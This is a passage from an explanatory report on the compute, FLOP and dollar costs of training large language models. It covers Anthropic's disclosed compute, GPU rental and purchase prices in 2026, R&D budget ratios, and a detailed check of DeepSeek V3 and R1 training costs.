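- His new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which comes to 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He now assumes 16-bit arithmetic on about 25,000 H100s.

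Total FLOP fell by a factor of four, but the number of chips fell only by a factor of two because the precision changed. The second formula gives a similar answer, since 25,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation deliver 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

Nesov also cut his estimate for the large model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027, from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit. These are one person's guesses, and he still expects the biggest runs to be far above 10²⁶ FLOP. The 4,000 H100s would need 30 years to complete a run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

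The disclosure doesn't rule out such runs. It covers only "most" released models, and Nesov reads it as consistent with more than 10²⁶ for Anthropic's largest ones, Mythos and Fable. It also doesn't cover three unreleased models. The strongest scores 186.3 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

### What the disclosure changes for a small group

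The final training run is closer to a small group's reach than most people thought. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100 days on about 29,000 H100s or 12,000 Blackwells. A group with 4,000 Blackwells could do it in about 290 days with 16-bit arithmetic, or in 145 days at best with 8-bit. That would occupy the whole cluster for a long time, and a rival would probably release its next model first, but the run is no longer unrealistic. The Claude models that took considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP are closer still to a small group's reach.

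Matching the FLOP total would not produce the same model, however. Anthropic's totals are low because of methods it found through its own research and has mostly kept private. According to Transformer, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some people suspect that xAI lacked the other labs' algorithmic improvements.

Finding those improvements takes a lot of compute, which Kaplan still calls perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which

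software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × (R&D compute)⁰·⁴⁵

With the same researchers and a hundredth of the compute, a group would make progress at about an eighth of the speed. The exponents are assumptions, and the equation leaves out that a small group can copy what others publish.

When the final training run takes less compute, rules that use compute to identify powerful models also become less effective, and their training is harder to detect from the size of a cluster.

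### Why real runs fall short of the formula

A team can calculate its utilisation from the training log, which records how many tokens the cluster processes per second:

utilisation = 6 × N × tokens per second ÷ (chips × peak speed)

For the 340-billion-parameter model on 4,000 H100s, 40 per cent utilisation corresponds to about 780,000 tokens per second. If the logged rate is 590,000, utilisation is 30 per cent and the run will take 133 days instead of 100. The "GPU utilisation" figure in common monitoring tools measures only how often a chip is doing anything, so it can read nearly 100 per cent while the chip does a fifth of the arithmetic it could.

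**Network speed.** The chips have to combine their results after every training step, and in large models they also exchange data during the step. Some of this communication can happen while they calculate, but they spend the rest of it waiting. If a step takes 10 seconds of calculation and 2.5 seconds of waiting, a run that would otherwise reach 50 per cent utilisation reaches 40. One slow machine or faulty cable can hold up all the others. In the log, the time per step rises and tokens per second per chip fall as the team adds machines. The run takes more days and so costs more. Mixture-of-experts models are often slowed the most because they send tokens back and forth between chips that hold different experts, and *Hugging Carbon* warns that their overheads go well beyond the FLOP count.

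**Memory.** Ordinary training with 16-bit arithmetic needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the gradients (the calculated changes) and the optimiser's running averages. A model with 340 billion parameters therefore needs 5.4 terabytes, which fills 68 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, without counting intermediate results. The mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters needs over 300 H100s, because its inactive experts also take up memory.

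Teams that run short of memory often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. In the extreme case, this repeats the whole forward pass and raises the arithmetic from 6N to 8N per token. A quarter of the chips' work is then repetition, which the utilisation formula rightly excludes. Signs of a memory shortage in the log are out-of-memory errors, or high power draw with few tokens per second. Like a slow network, recalculation increases the GPU-hours billed for the same number of tokens.

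**Hardware failures.** If a fault stops the job once every 50,000 GPU-hours, a run on 4,000 GPUs stops every 12.5 hours, or about 190 times in 100 days. If the team saves the model every hour, each stop destroys half an hour of work on average. If replacing the machine and restarting takes another half hour, the run loses 8 per cent of its time. Saving more often reduces the lost work but takes time. If each save pauses training for one minute, the best interval is about √(2 × 1 × 750) = 39 minutes, where 750 is the number of minutes between faults.

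With 100,000 chips, the same fault rate would stop the job every 30 minutes, and a team that saved checkpoints hourly would make almost no progress. Small groups face fewer interruptions because they use fewer chips. Failures appear in the log as gaps between timestamps and repeated step numbers. The rental company usually charges for the lost hours unless the contract gives credit for broken machines.

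Training sometimes hits a **loss spike**, a sudden jump in the loss caused by a bad batch of data, a learning rate that is too high or a rounding problem, which is more likely at low precision. The loss may recover on its own. If it doesn't, the team goes back to an earlier checkpoint, skips some data or changes a setting, and trains that stretch again. Going back 12 hours on 4,000 chips wastes 48,000 GPU-hours. Tokens per second stay normal throughout, so utilisation doesn't reflect the waste. To measure it, the team has to compare the tokens that went into the final model with the GPU-hours it paid for.

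In reinforcement learning, the model first writes its attempts, one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must read the active parameters from memory but do only 2N operations with them, so they spend much of their time waiting for memory. Long attempts also continue after short ones finish, which can leave chips idle. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, so the figure is uncertain. In the log, writing the attempts takes most of each step, and the chips draw less power than in pretraining.

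This is why post-training can account for a much larger share of a model's cost than of its FLOP. Suppose the team with 4,000 H100s spends 80 days on pretraining at 40 per cent utilisation and 20 days on reinforcement learning at 10 per cent. Reinforcement learning takes a fifth of the GPU-hours and contributes 6 per cent of the FLOP. If failures and loss spikes also waste a tenth of the pretraining time, the cluster delivers about 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, 23 per cent less than the formula predicts, and the team still pays for all 9.6 million GPU-hours.

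## Pricing the final run and everything around it

At late-2026 prices, renting 4,000 H100s for 100 days costs about $26 million. For a group that owns the chips, the same run costs about $18 million in depreciation and electricity, before interest. Both figures cover only the 9.6 million GPU-hours of the final run. A small company that also has to pay for experiments, staff and data should expect to spend at least $50 million.

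### Rental prices in late 2026

*H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour for an H100 on demand. The price depends on the provider, the size of the machine and how long the customer commits.

Contract prices are the best guide for a long run, because most rentals by value are contracts of six months or more at prices that never appear online. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 providers and customers, reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 on an index of transactions with neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The median advertised price that week was $3.53. Amazon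 charges $5.97 an hour for prepaid blocks of time, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

| Type of price | Date | Per GPU-hour | 9.6 million GPU-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 | $16.3 million | SemiAnalysis |
| One-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 | $22.6 million | SemiAnalysis |
| Neocloud transactions | October 2026 | $2.74 | $26.3 million | EconoTimes |
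| Median advertised price | October 2026 | $3.53 | $33.9 million | EconoTimes |
| Amazon prepaid block | October 2026 | $5.97 | $57.3 million | IntuitionLabs |
| Most expensive on-demand servers | 2026 | $12.29 | $118 million | Narahari |

The same run therefore cost about $10 million more in October 2026 than a year earlier, although the two indices don't measure quite the same thing. At $2.74 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.9 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of the 2026 Claude models used, would cost about $190 million.

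Newer chips aren't necessarily cheaper to train on. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts two Blackwell chips, the B200 and the B300, at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour in late November. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so at equal utilisation it is cheaper to train on only if an H100 rents for more than about $3.80 an hour. The Blackwell figures are six weeks newer and may come from a different kind of index, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. SemiAnalysis also finds that H100s can offer the best value for training.

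A small company may not be able to rent 4,000 chips for only 100 days. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. Most large neoclouds prefer contracts of at least a year, and they can now ask for larger prepayments. A one-year contract for 4,000 H100s costs $96 million at $2.74 an hour, even if the company needs them for only 100 days. The company could instead rent 1,100 chips for the year and get the same 9.6 million GPU-hours for $26 million, but the run would take the whole year. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers subletting part of their clusters, which could recover some of the cost.

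Customers without a fixed-price contract can also see prices rise mid-project. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four types of Nvidia GPU by 17 to 21 per cent on 1 October 2026. A 20 per cent rise halfway through the example run would add $2.6 million to its cost.

### Buying the same cluster

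For a group that owns its chips, the cost is

cost of run = purchase price × (days of run ÷ days of useful life) + electricity

Purchase prices are harder to find than rental prices, and the available ones come from companies that rent out GPUs, which have a reason to make buying look expensive. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists a single card, without a server, at $25,000 to $35,000. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) gives $200,000 to $320,000 for an eight-GPU server. That range is exactly eight times its price for one GPU, so it probably excludes the rest of the server. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* puts Nvidia's complete eight-GPU system at $400,000 or more.

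Five hundred of those systems cost $200 million. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, add 23 per cent for the network that connects the machines, for a total of $246 million. Buying therefore costs more than nine times as much upfront as renting for one run. At GMI Cloud's lowest server price, the total would be $123 million.

If the chips last four years, a 100-day run uses 6.8 per cent of their life, or $16.8 million of the $246 million. If they last six years, the figure is $11.2 million. Financial analysts have criticised cloud companies for assuming six years. But SemiAnalysis reports that some customers are renewing H100 contracts at the price they agreed two or three years ago, which suggests the chips keep their value longer than the critics expected.

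Electricity adds little to the cost. If each GPU draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run uses about 13 million kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1.3 million.

Interest matters more. At 10 per cent a year, borrowing $246 million costs $6.7 million over 100 days, which raises the cost of the run from $18 million to $25 million and removes nearly all the savings from owning instead of renting. The calculation also assumes that the cluster is always busy. If it sits idle half the time, each run's share of the purchase price doubles, and owning costs more than renting.

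Buying becomes cheaper than renting at $2.74 after about 2.7 years of continuous use, not counting interest, a building and technicians. A company that plans one run should rent. Buying makes more sense for a university, which can share the machine among many projects and may have a grant that covers the purchase. Any buyer should check delivery times early, since GMI Cloud gives 6 to 12 months and Fluence two to three weeks.

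### What frontier runs have cost

Cottier and colleagues used the ownership method on 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The cost of the final run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). When they used rental prices instead, costs grew at a similar rate, 2.6-fold a year, but were about twice as high on average. A rental price includes the provider's costs and profit, while many of the developers owned their hardware.

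They also estimated the wider cost of developing four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. This time they included experiments and the pay of research staff. Chips and other hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the total, staff 29 to 49 per cent, and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

A 2024 study projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Costs have since grown somewhat more slowly than that trend. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. The record cost has about doubled each year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which is at the bottom of the 2024 study's range. Epoch AI's estimates cover only some models and depend on guesses about training compute, which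 were too high for many Claude models.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

The price quoted for a model usually covers only the final training run, as DeepSeek's did for V3. Denain and Wu estimated the share of R&D compute spending that goes to final runs at three companies. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
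|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |

MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI figure is an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. None of the three companies published the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it. They took the training compute of each released model, converted it to GPU-hours with an assumed utilisation, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different random values. Each repetition used the same price and utilisation for every model, because they assume both depend largely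 on the market and the period, not on the model.

The spending periods differ between companies and don't match the models' release dates. Denain and Wu assumed that a company pays for a model about three months before releasing it, so they compared MiniMax's spending up to September 2025 with its model releases for all of 2025. Early experiments for a model that took a year to develop would fall outside this window.

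MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because the final run of one video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5. That figure is probably too low, because total spending still includes the money MiniMax spent on experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's share of 12.3 per cent is probably too high, because its $216 million total covers only services bought from other companies and leaves out any research it did on its own hardware.

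These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because GPUs spend more time idle during experiments while researchers fix bugs or prepare the next test.

If copying lets followers skip experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their spending than of OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai's share doesn't fit because it is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

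If a small company had the same ratio of R&D compute spending to final-run cost as MiniMax or Z.ai, a $26 million final run would imply $116 million to $214 million of R&D compute. That range is probably too high for a team that makes a single language model, because MiniMax and Z.ai each released several models in the period, including video models in MiniMax's case.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of the company's R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. Accounts differ on what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research. A Korean summary, 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), describes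 it as safety's share of the AI-led research. Neither percentage separates final runs from experiments, so they don't help to check Denain and Wu's ratios.

### Staff, data and testing

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn about $100,000 to $200,000, roughly half as much even after adjusting for China's lower prices. Universities generally pay doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers well under $100,000. Before benefits and overheads, ten junior researchers cost about $3.5 million a year at a leading US lab, $1 million to $2 million at DeepSeek and less than $1 million at a university. Low pay makes a university project cheaper but makes it harder to keep engineers who can run thousands of GPUs reliably.

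Cottier and colleagues' figure of 29 to 49 per cent for staff includes company shares and assumes that the developer owns its chips. If compute cost twice as much, as rented compute did on average in their study, the same staff would make up 17 to 32 per cent. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of press reports on Anthropic's projections, training and serving models took about 70 per cent of the company's spending in 2025, which leaves at most about 30 per cent for staff.

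Developers rarely publish what they pay for training data, reinforcement-learning environments or evaluation, so a planner has to estimate these from unit costs. Synthetic data can be cheap. Epoch AI says developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. SemiAnalysis paid about $5 per million tokens for its own use of AI models in early 2026. At that price, 4 billion tokens cost $20,000 and 100 billion cost $500,000. The real cost could be several times higher, because providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. Some providers forbid customers from training competing models on the output.

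A reinforcement learning environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a checker that scores the result. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs five hours to build and test each task, a thousand tasks cost $500,000. Distillation doesn't remove this cost. Epoch AI expects companies with little compute to still need their own environments if they want models that reason well across many kinds of task.

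Evaluation with written questions is cheap by comparison. Testing 20 versions of a model on 10,000 questions each, with 10,000 tokens per answer, takes 2 billion tokens, which cost $10,000 at the same price. Human graders cost much more. At $60 an hour, spending half an hour on each of 5,000 answers costs $150,000.

### A budget from first experiment to release

The budget below is for a company that rents its chips and trains one language model with a final run of 9.6 million GPU-hours, including post-training. In the low case, the company follows a published recipe and pays $2.74 per GPU-hour. It spends half as much on experiments, failed runs and synthetic data as on the final run. In the high case, it develops its own methods, pays $3.53 per GPU-hour and divides its compute between final runs and other R&D in the same ratio as MiniMax. The amounts for data, environments, evaluation and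 staff are assumptions.

| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $26.3 million | $33.9 million |
| Experiments, failed runs and synthetic data | $13.2 million | $116.1 million |
| Buying, cleaning and storing data | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | $0.5 million (1,000 tasks) | $5 million (10,000 tasks) |
| Evaluation | $0.5 million | $2 million |
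| Staff, with benefits and overheads | $5 million (20 people, 12 months, $250,000 a year each) | $33.8 million (50 people, 18 months, $450,000 a year each) |
| Reserve | $4.6 million (10%) | $39.1 million (20%) |
| **Total** | **$51 million** | **$235 million** |

The low case is near the limit of what a small group can raise, and the high case is far beyond it. A company that split $51 million in the high case's proportions could afford a final run of about 2.1 million GPU-hours, or 860 chips for 100 days. That run would use 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of the original run's compute.

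The low case also assumes that the company pays only for the hours it needs. If it has to sign a one-year contract, it can rent about 1,650 chips and use them for everything. That provides the same 14.4 million GPU-hours at the same price, but the experiments take four months and the final run takes eight.

Companies seldom publish accounts of failed budgets, so the size of each item is the best guide to which omissions are dangerous. Experiments are the largest item, and a company that raises $30 million because the final run costs $26 million can't pay for them even in the low case. Delay is the next largest danger for a company that has already rented its cluster. Leaving 4,000 chips idle for 30 days because of unclean data or a software problem costs $7.9 million, more than the low case allows for staff for the whole year. Leaving out evaluation or data would do less damage to the budget,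 but it could ruin the model.

### What a published recipe can replace

A group that copies a published recipe can skip most of the search for a good design. It can reuse the model's shape, the ratio of tokens to parameters, the learning rate, the rules for filtering text and the order of the training stages. Hoffmann and colleagues needed over 400 training runs to find the ratio alone.

Copying can work even when the developer leaves out important details. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. An academic group can accept that delay more easily than a company that has to sell its model against newer ones.

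The group still has to test its own software, data and cluster. A learning rate that worked for another team can make training unstable if the data or numerical precision differs, and a network fault may appear only when thousands of chips run together. A rehearsal with 1 per cent of the final run's GPU-hours costs about $260,000 at $2.74 an hour. Ten rehearsals would use a fifth of the low case's experiment budget, and one could pay for itself by preventing a day's delay on the full cluster.

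## Checking the DeepSeek figures: cost, chips and team size

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, with a technical report that put the cost of training at $5.576 million. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "a joke of a budget" the same day. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that scored close to OpenAI's o1. Its chatbot reached the top of Apple's US app chart within a week. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss at the time.

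By that time many people took "$6 million" to be the full cost of catching up with OpenAI. If that was right, AI companies would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips, so investors sold Nvidia shares. But the figure was for V3, not R1, covered a single training run, and assumed a rental price for the chips. It had also been public for a month. Nvidia's share price is a poor guide to what models cost. It rose by more than 4 per cent on the day DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, according to weijinresearch in *DeepSeek-V4: A Need for Reassessment*.

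### The V3 run

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the run and multiplies them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek did not pay this amount in rent, since it describes the cluster as its own.

The GPU-hours can be checked against the size of the model. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

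6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pretraining took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours. To do that much arithmetic in that time, each chip had to average 343 trillion operations a second, 35 per cent of the H800's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the peak is higher, so its true utilisation was lower. A competent team can reach these rates. With 2,048 chips, 2.664 million GPU-hours takes 54 days, which is consistent with the "less than two months" given in the report.

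*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result with its own cost model, which predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its dollar figure is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. The claim about V3's final run is therefore believable without assuming a secret method. DeepSeek cut the cost with a sparse model, low-precision arithmetic and careful engineering.

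The GPU rental price is the least certain part of the figure, but changing it doesn't change the total much. At $2.74 an hour, the rental price of an H100 in October 2026, the same run would cost $7.6 million.

The costs left out of the figure matter far more. DeepSeek states in the report's introduction that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation removes or changes one part of a design to measure its contribution.) Some of that research produced V2, an earlier model in which DeepSeek tested the two main features of V3's architecture. The report also describes trials of 8-bit against 16-bit training, a new way to balance work between experts, and predicting several tokens at once.

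The entry for post-training is 5,000 GPU-hours, or less than two and a half hours on the whole cluster. During that stage V3 learned from the outputs of an early model in the R1 series, and the V3 total doesn't include the cost of making that model. By contrast, *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a much smaller open model, gives a figure that covers all the time from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, including repeated post-training runs to find good settings. The total was about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

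### The R1 run

The first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025, gave no cost. DeepSeek supplied one in September, when *Nature* published the paper. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team used "64*8" H800s, meaning 64 machines with eight chips each, or 512 chips in total. Some news reports misread this as 648.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from V3's base model, using only reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. This took about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 took roughly another 80 hours (41,000 GPU-hours), and producing the example answers for its supervised training took 5,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the three come to $294,000. The paper describes the R1 stage as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four full days is 96 hours, which would add only about $16,000.

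| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Both models** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

In September, some headlines made the opposite mistake to the January headlines and reported that R1 had cost $294,000. That figure covers only turning V3's base model into R1. Anyone who has to train the base model first must pay nearly all of the costs in the table.

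The R1-Zero hours are also plausible. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. If the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the chips would have run at 3.5 per cent of their 16-bit peak. That is very low, but within the 1 to 10 per cent range that Denain and Wu use for reinforcement learning in their appendix.

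*DeepSeek-R1* also mentions some work without giving its cost. The team tested its methods on A100s with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model before the full-size run. The cost table has no separate line for the reward models, which score answers that a simple rule can't check. DeepSeek trained these models on 66,000 pairs of answers and 106,000 prompts with safety labels.

### Chips, experiments and salaries

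Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. The fund bought its cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted their sale to China, and has said the cluster cost 1 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million.

The best-known estimate of how many GPUs DeepSeek had by January 2025 comes from *DeepSeek Debates*, by SemiAnalysis. It put the total at about 60,000, shared with High-Flyer: 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. SemiAnalysis estimated that such a fleet would cost about $1.6 billion for the servers and $944 million to operate.

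SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chip supply chains and data centres, relied on its own industry information, so outsiders can check its multiplication but not its chip count. The H100s are the most disputed part of the estimate because exporting them to China was illegal. Nvidia said in June 2025 that its review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia has an interest in that answer, and DeepSeek has never published an inventory. Others misreported the estimate of "50,000 Hopper chips", which includes the slower H20s, as 50,000 H100s.

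SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's fleet comes to about 28,000 H100 equivalents, or 18,000 without the disputed H100s. The chips that trained V3 were between 7 and 12 per cent of that. Even if we count only the A100s and the 2,048 H800s, DeepSeek had a second cluster with more chips than V3's, and it confirms that it used A100s for R1's trial runs.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what its experiments cost. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, R&D compute cost 4.4 to 10.4 times as much as final runs. Those ratios would put DeepSeek's R&D compute for V3 and R1 at $26 million to $61 million. Salaries would be of the same order, at $20 million to $40 million a year for 200 people earning the $100,000 to $200,000 that Epoch AI reports for DeepSeek's junior researchers.

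| What "the cost of DeepSeek" could mean | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Turning V3's base model into R1 | $0.3 million | DeepSeek, at an assumed rent |
| Final run of V3 | $5.6 million | DeepSeek, at an assumed rent |
| One year of salaries | $20–40 million | Calculation for 200 people |
| R&D compute for both models | $26–61 million | Ratios from other companies |
| Buying 2,048 GPUs and their network | $63–126 million | H100 prices given earlier |
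| Servers for the whole fleet | $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis, disputed |

The rows overlap, so they can't all be added up. A group that wants to repeat the V3 run on rented chips can start from the second row. A group that wants to do what DeepSeek did, including working out how to make the run so cheap, needs roughly the third and fourth rows combined, which is $46 million to $101 million, excluding the cost of buying chips.

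### Who built the models

*DeepSeek-R1* names 18 core contributors and about 175 others, and describes what each core contributor did. For example, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo created R1-Zero, and Junxiao Song devised the reinforcement learning algorithm. The core group was small, but it depended on colleagues who had built V3, the training software and the cluster.

Author lists are a rough guide to headcount because they include people who have left and some who contributed only briefly. SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's staff at about 150 in January 2025, fewer people than the R1 paper lists. By either count, DeepSeek is much larger than a university group but far smaller than a large lab.

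*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution, examines the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek had therefore built its team mostly from Chinese universities and companies, without needing to recruit many people back from American labs.

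High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, which had no outside investors until June 2026, so the team could spend on research for years without having to show investors any revenue. Few start-ups with $50 million in venture capital can go that long without revenue, and university groups usually lack the engineers.

### Was V3 cheaper than it should have been?

DeepSeek-V3 does show that a good model needed far fewer GPU-hours than most people assumed. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and concludes that pretraining was never much of a barrier. It argues that "the moat was a pricing structure, not a technical floor", and that disciplined engineering removed it. That inference is weak because it treats the final training run as the whole project.

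Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made nearly the opposite argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He thought V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. His calculation has three steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading American model that Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier, cost a few tens of millions of dollars.
2. Better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by about four times a year. A model as good as Sonnet should therefore have cost three to four times less by the end of 2024.
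3. V3 wasn't as good as Sonnet. Amodei treated the difference as worth another factor of two.

Together, these factors mean that a model on the trend would cost about one-eighth as much as Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $40 million, that would be $5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported.

The result depends on the second and third steps, which are judgements. If costs fall only 2.5-fold a year and V3 was as good as Sonnet, the expected price is $16 million, and DeepSeek beat the trend by a factor of almost three. DeepSeek's own tests give some support to the third step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while V3 solved 42.0 per cent. Sonnet also did better on graduate-level science questions. But on AIME, an American maths competition for school students, V3 scored 39.2 per cent and Sonnet 16.0.

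Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend restrictions on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But he seems right that the fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. V3's cost $5.6 million and Sonnet's cost a few tens of millions. That is a real saving, but much smaller than the gap between $5.6 million and a large lab's annual budget.

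He was less convincing when he said that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American labs. He relied on reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips. SemiAnalysis's figures for DeepSeek work out at about $640 million a year if they cover four years of ownership, whereas Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Anthropic's spending was closer to DeepSeek's, at $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023.

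Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much, 4 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek later disclosed 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, which suggests a slightly lower total. Those hours could have supplied at most 5 × 10²³ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, with every chip at full speed, and adding the 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3 gives no more than about 3.8 × 10²⁴. The o1 figure is much less certain because OpenAI has published nothing that would establish it.

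R1 also did not match o1 on every test. DeepSeek reported nearly equal scores on AIME, at 79.8 per cent for R1 and 79.2 for o1, but on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, R1 scored 30.1 and o1 scored 47.0. One would expect a smaller training budget to hurt here, because more parameters and more pretraining help a model store facts. DeepSeek also had the advantage of following o1, which had already shown that the idea worked.

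### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in late January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface. Neither company published the evidence. If the accusation is true, some of the quality of DeepSeek's models came from work that OpenAI had paid for, which the cost tables do not include.

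In the supplement to the R1 paper, DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It concedes that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It denies intentionally including such text in the final phase of pretraining, when developers usually train a model on their best data. DeepSeek says V4's pretraining data was mainly public information from the internet and licensed material.

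This denial covers only what was done "intentionally" and in "the final phase". A crawler could still have collected a lot of ChatGPT's writing without anyone choosing it, and no outsider can inspect the data.

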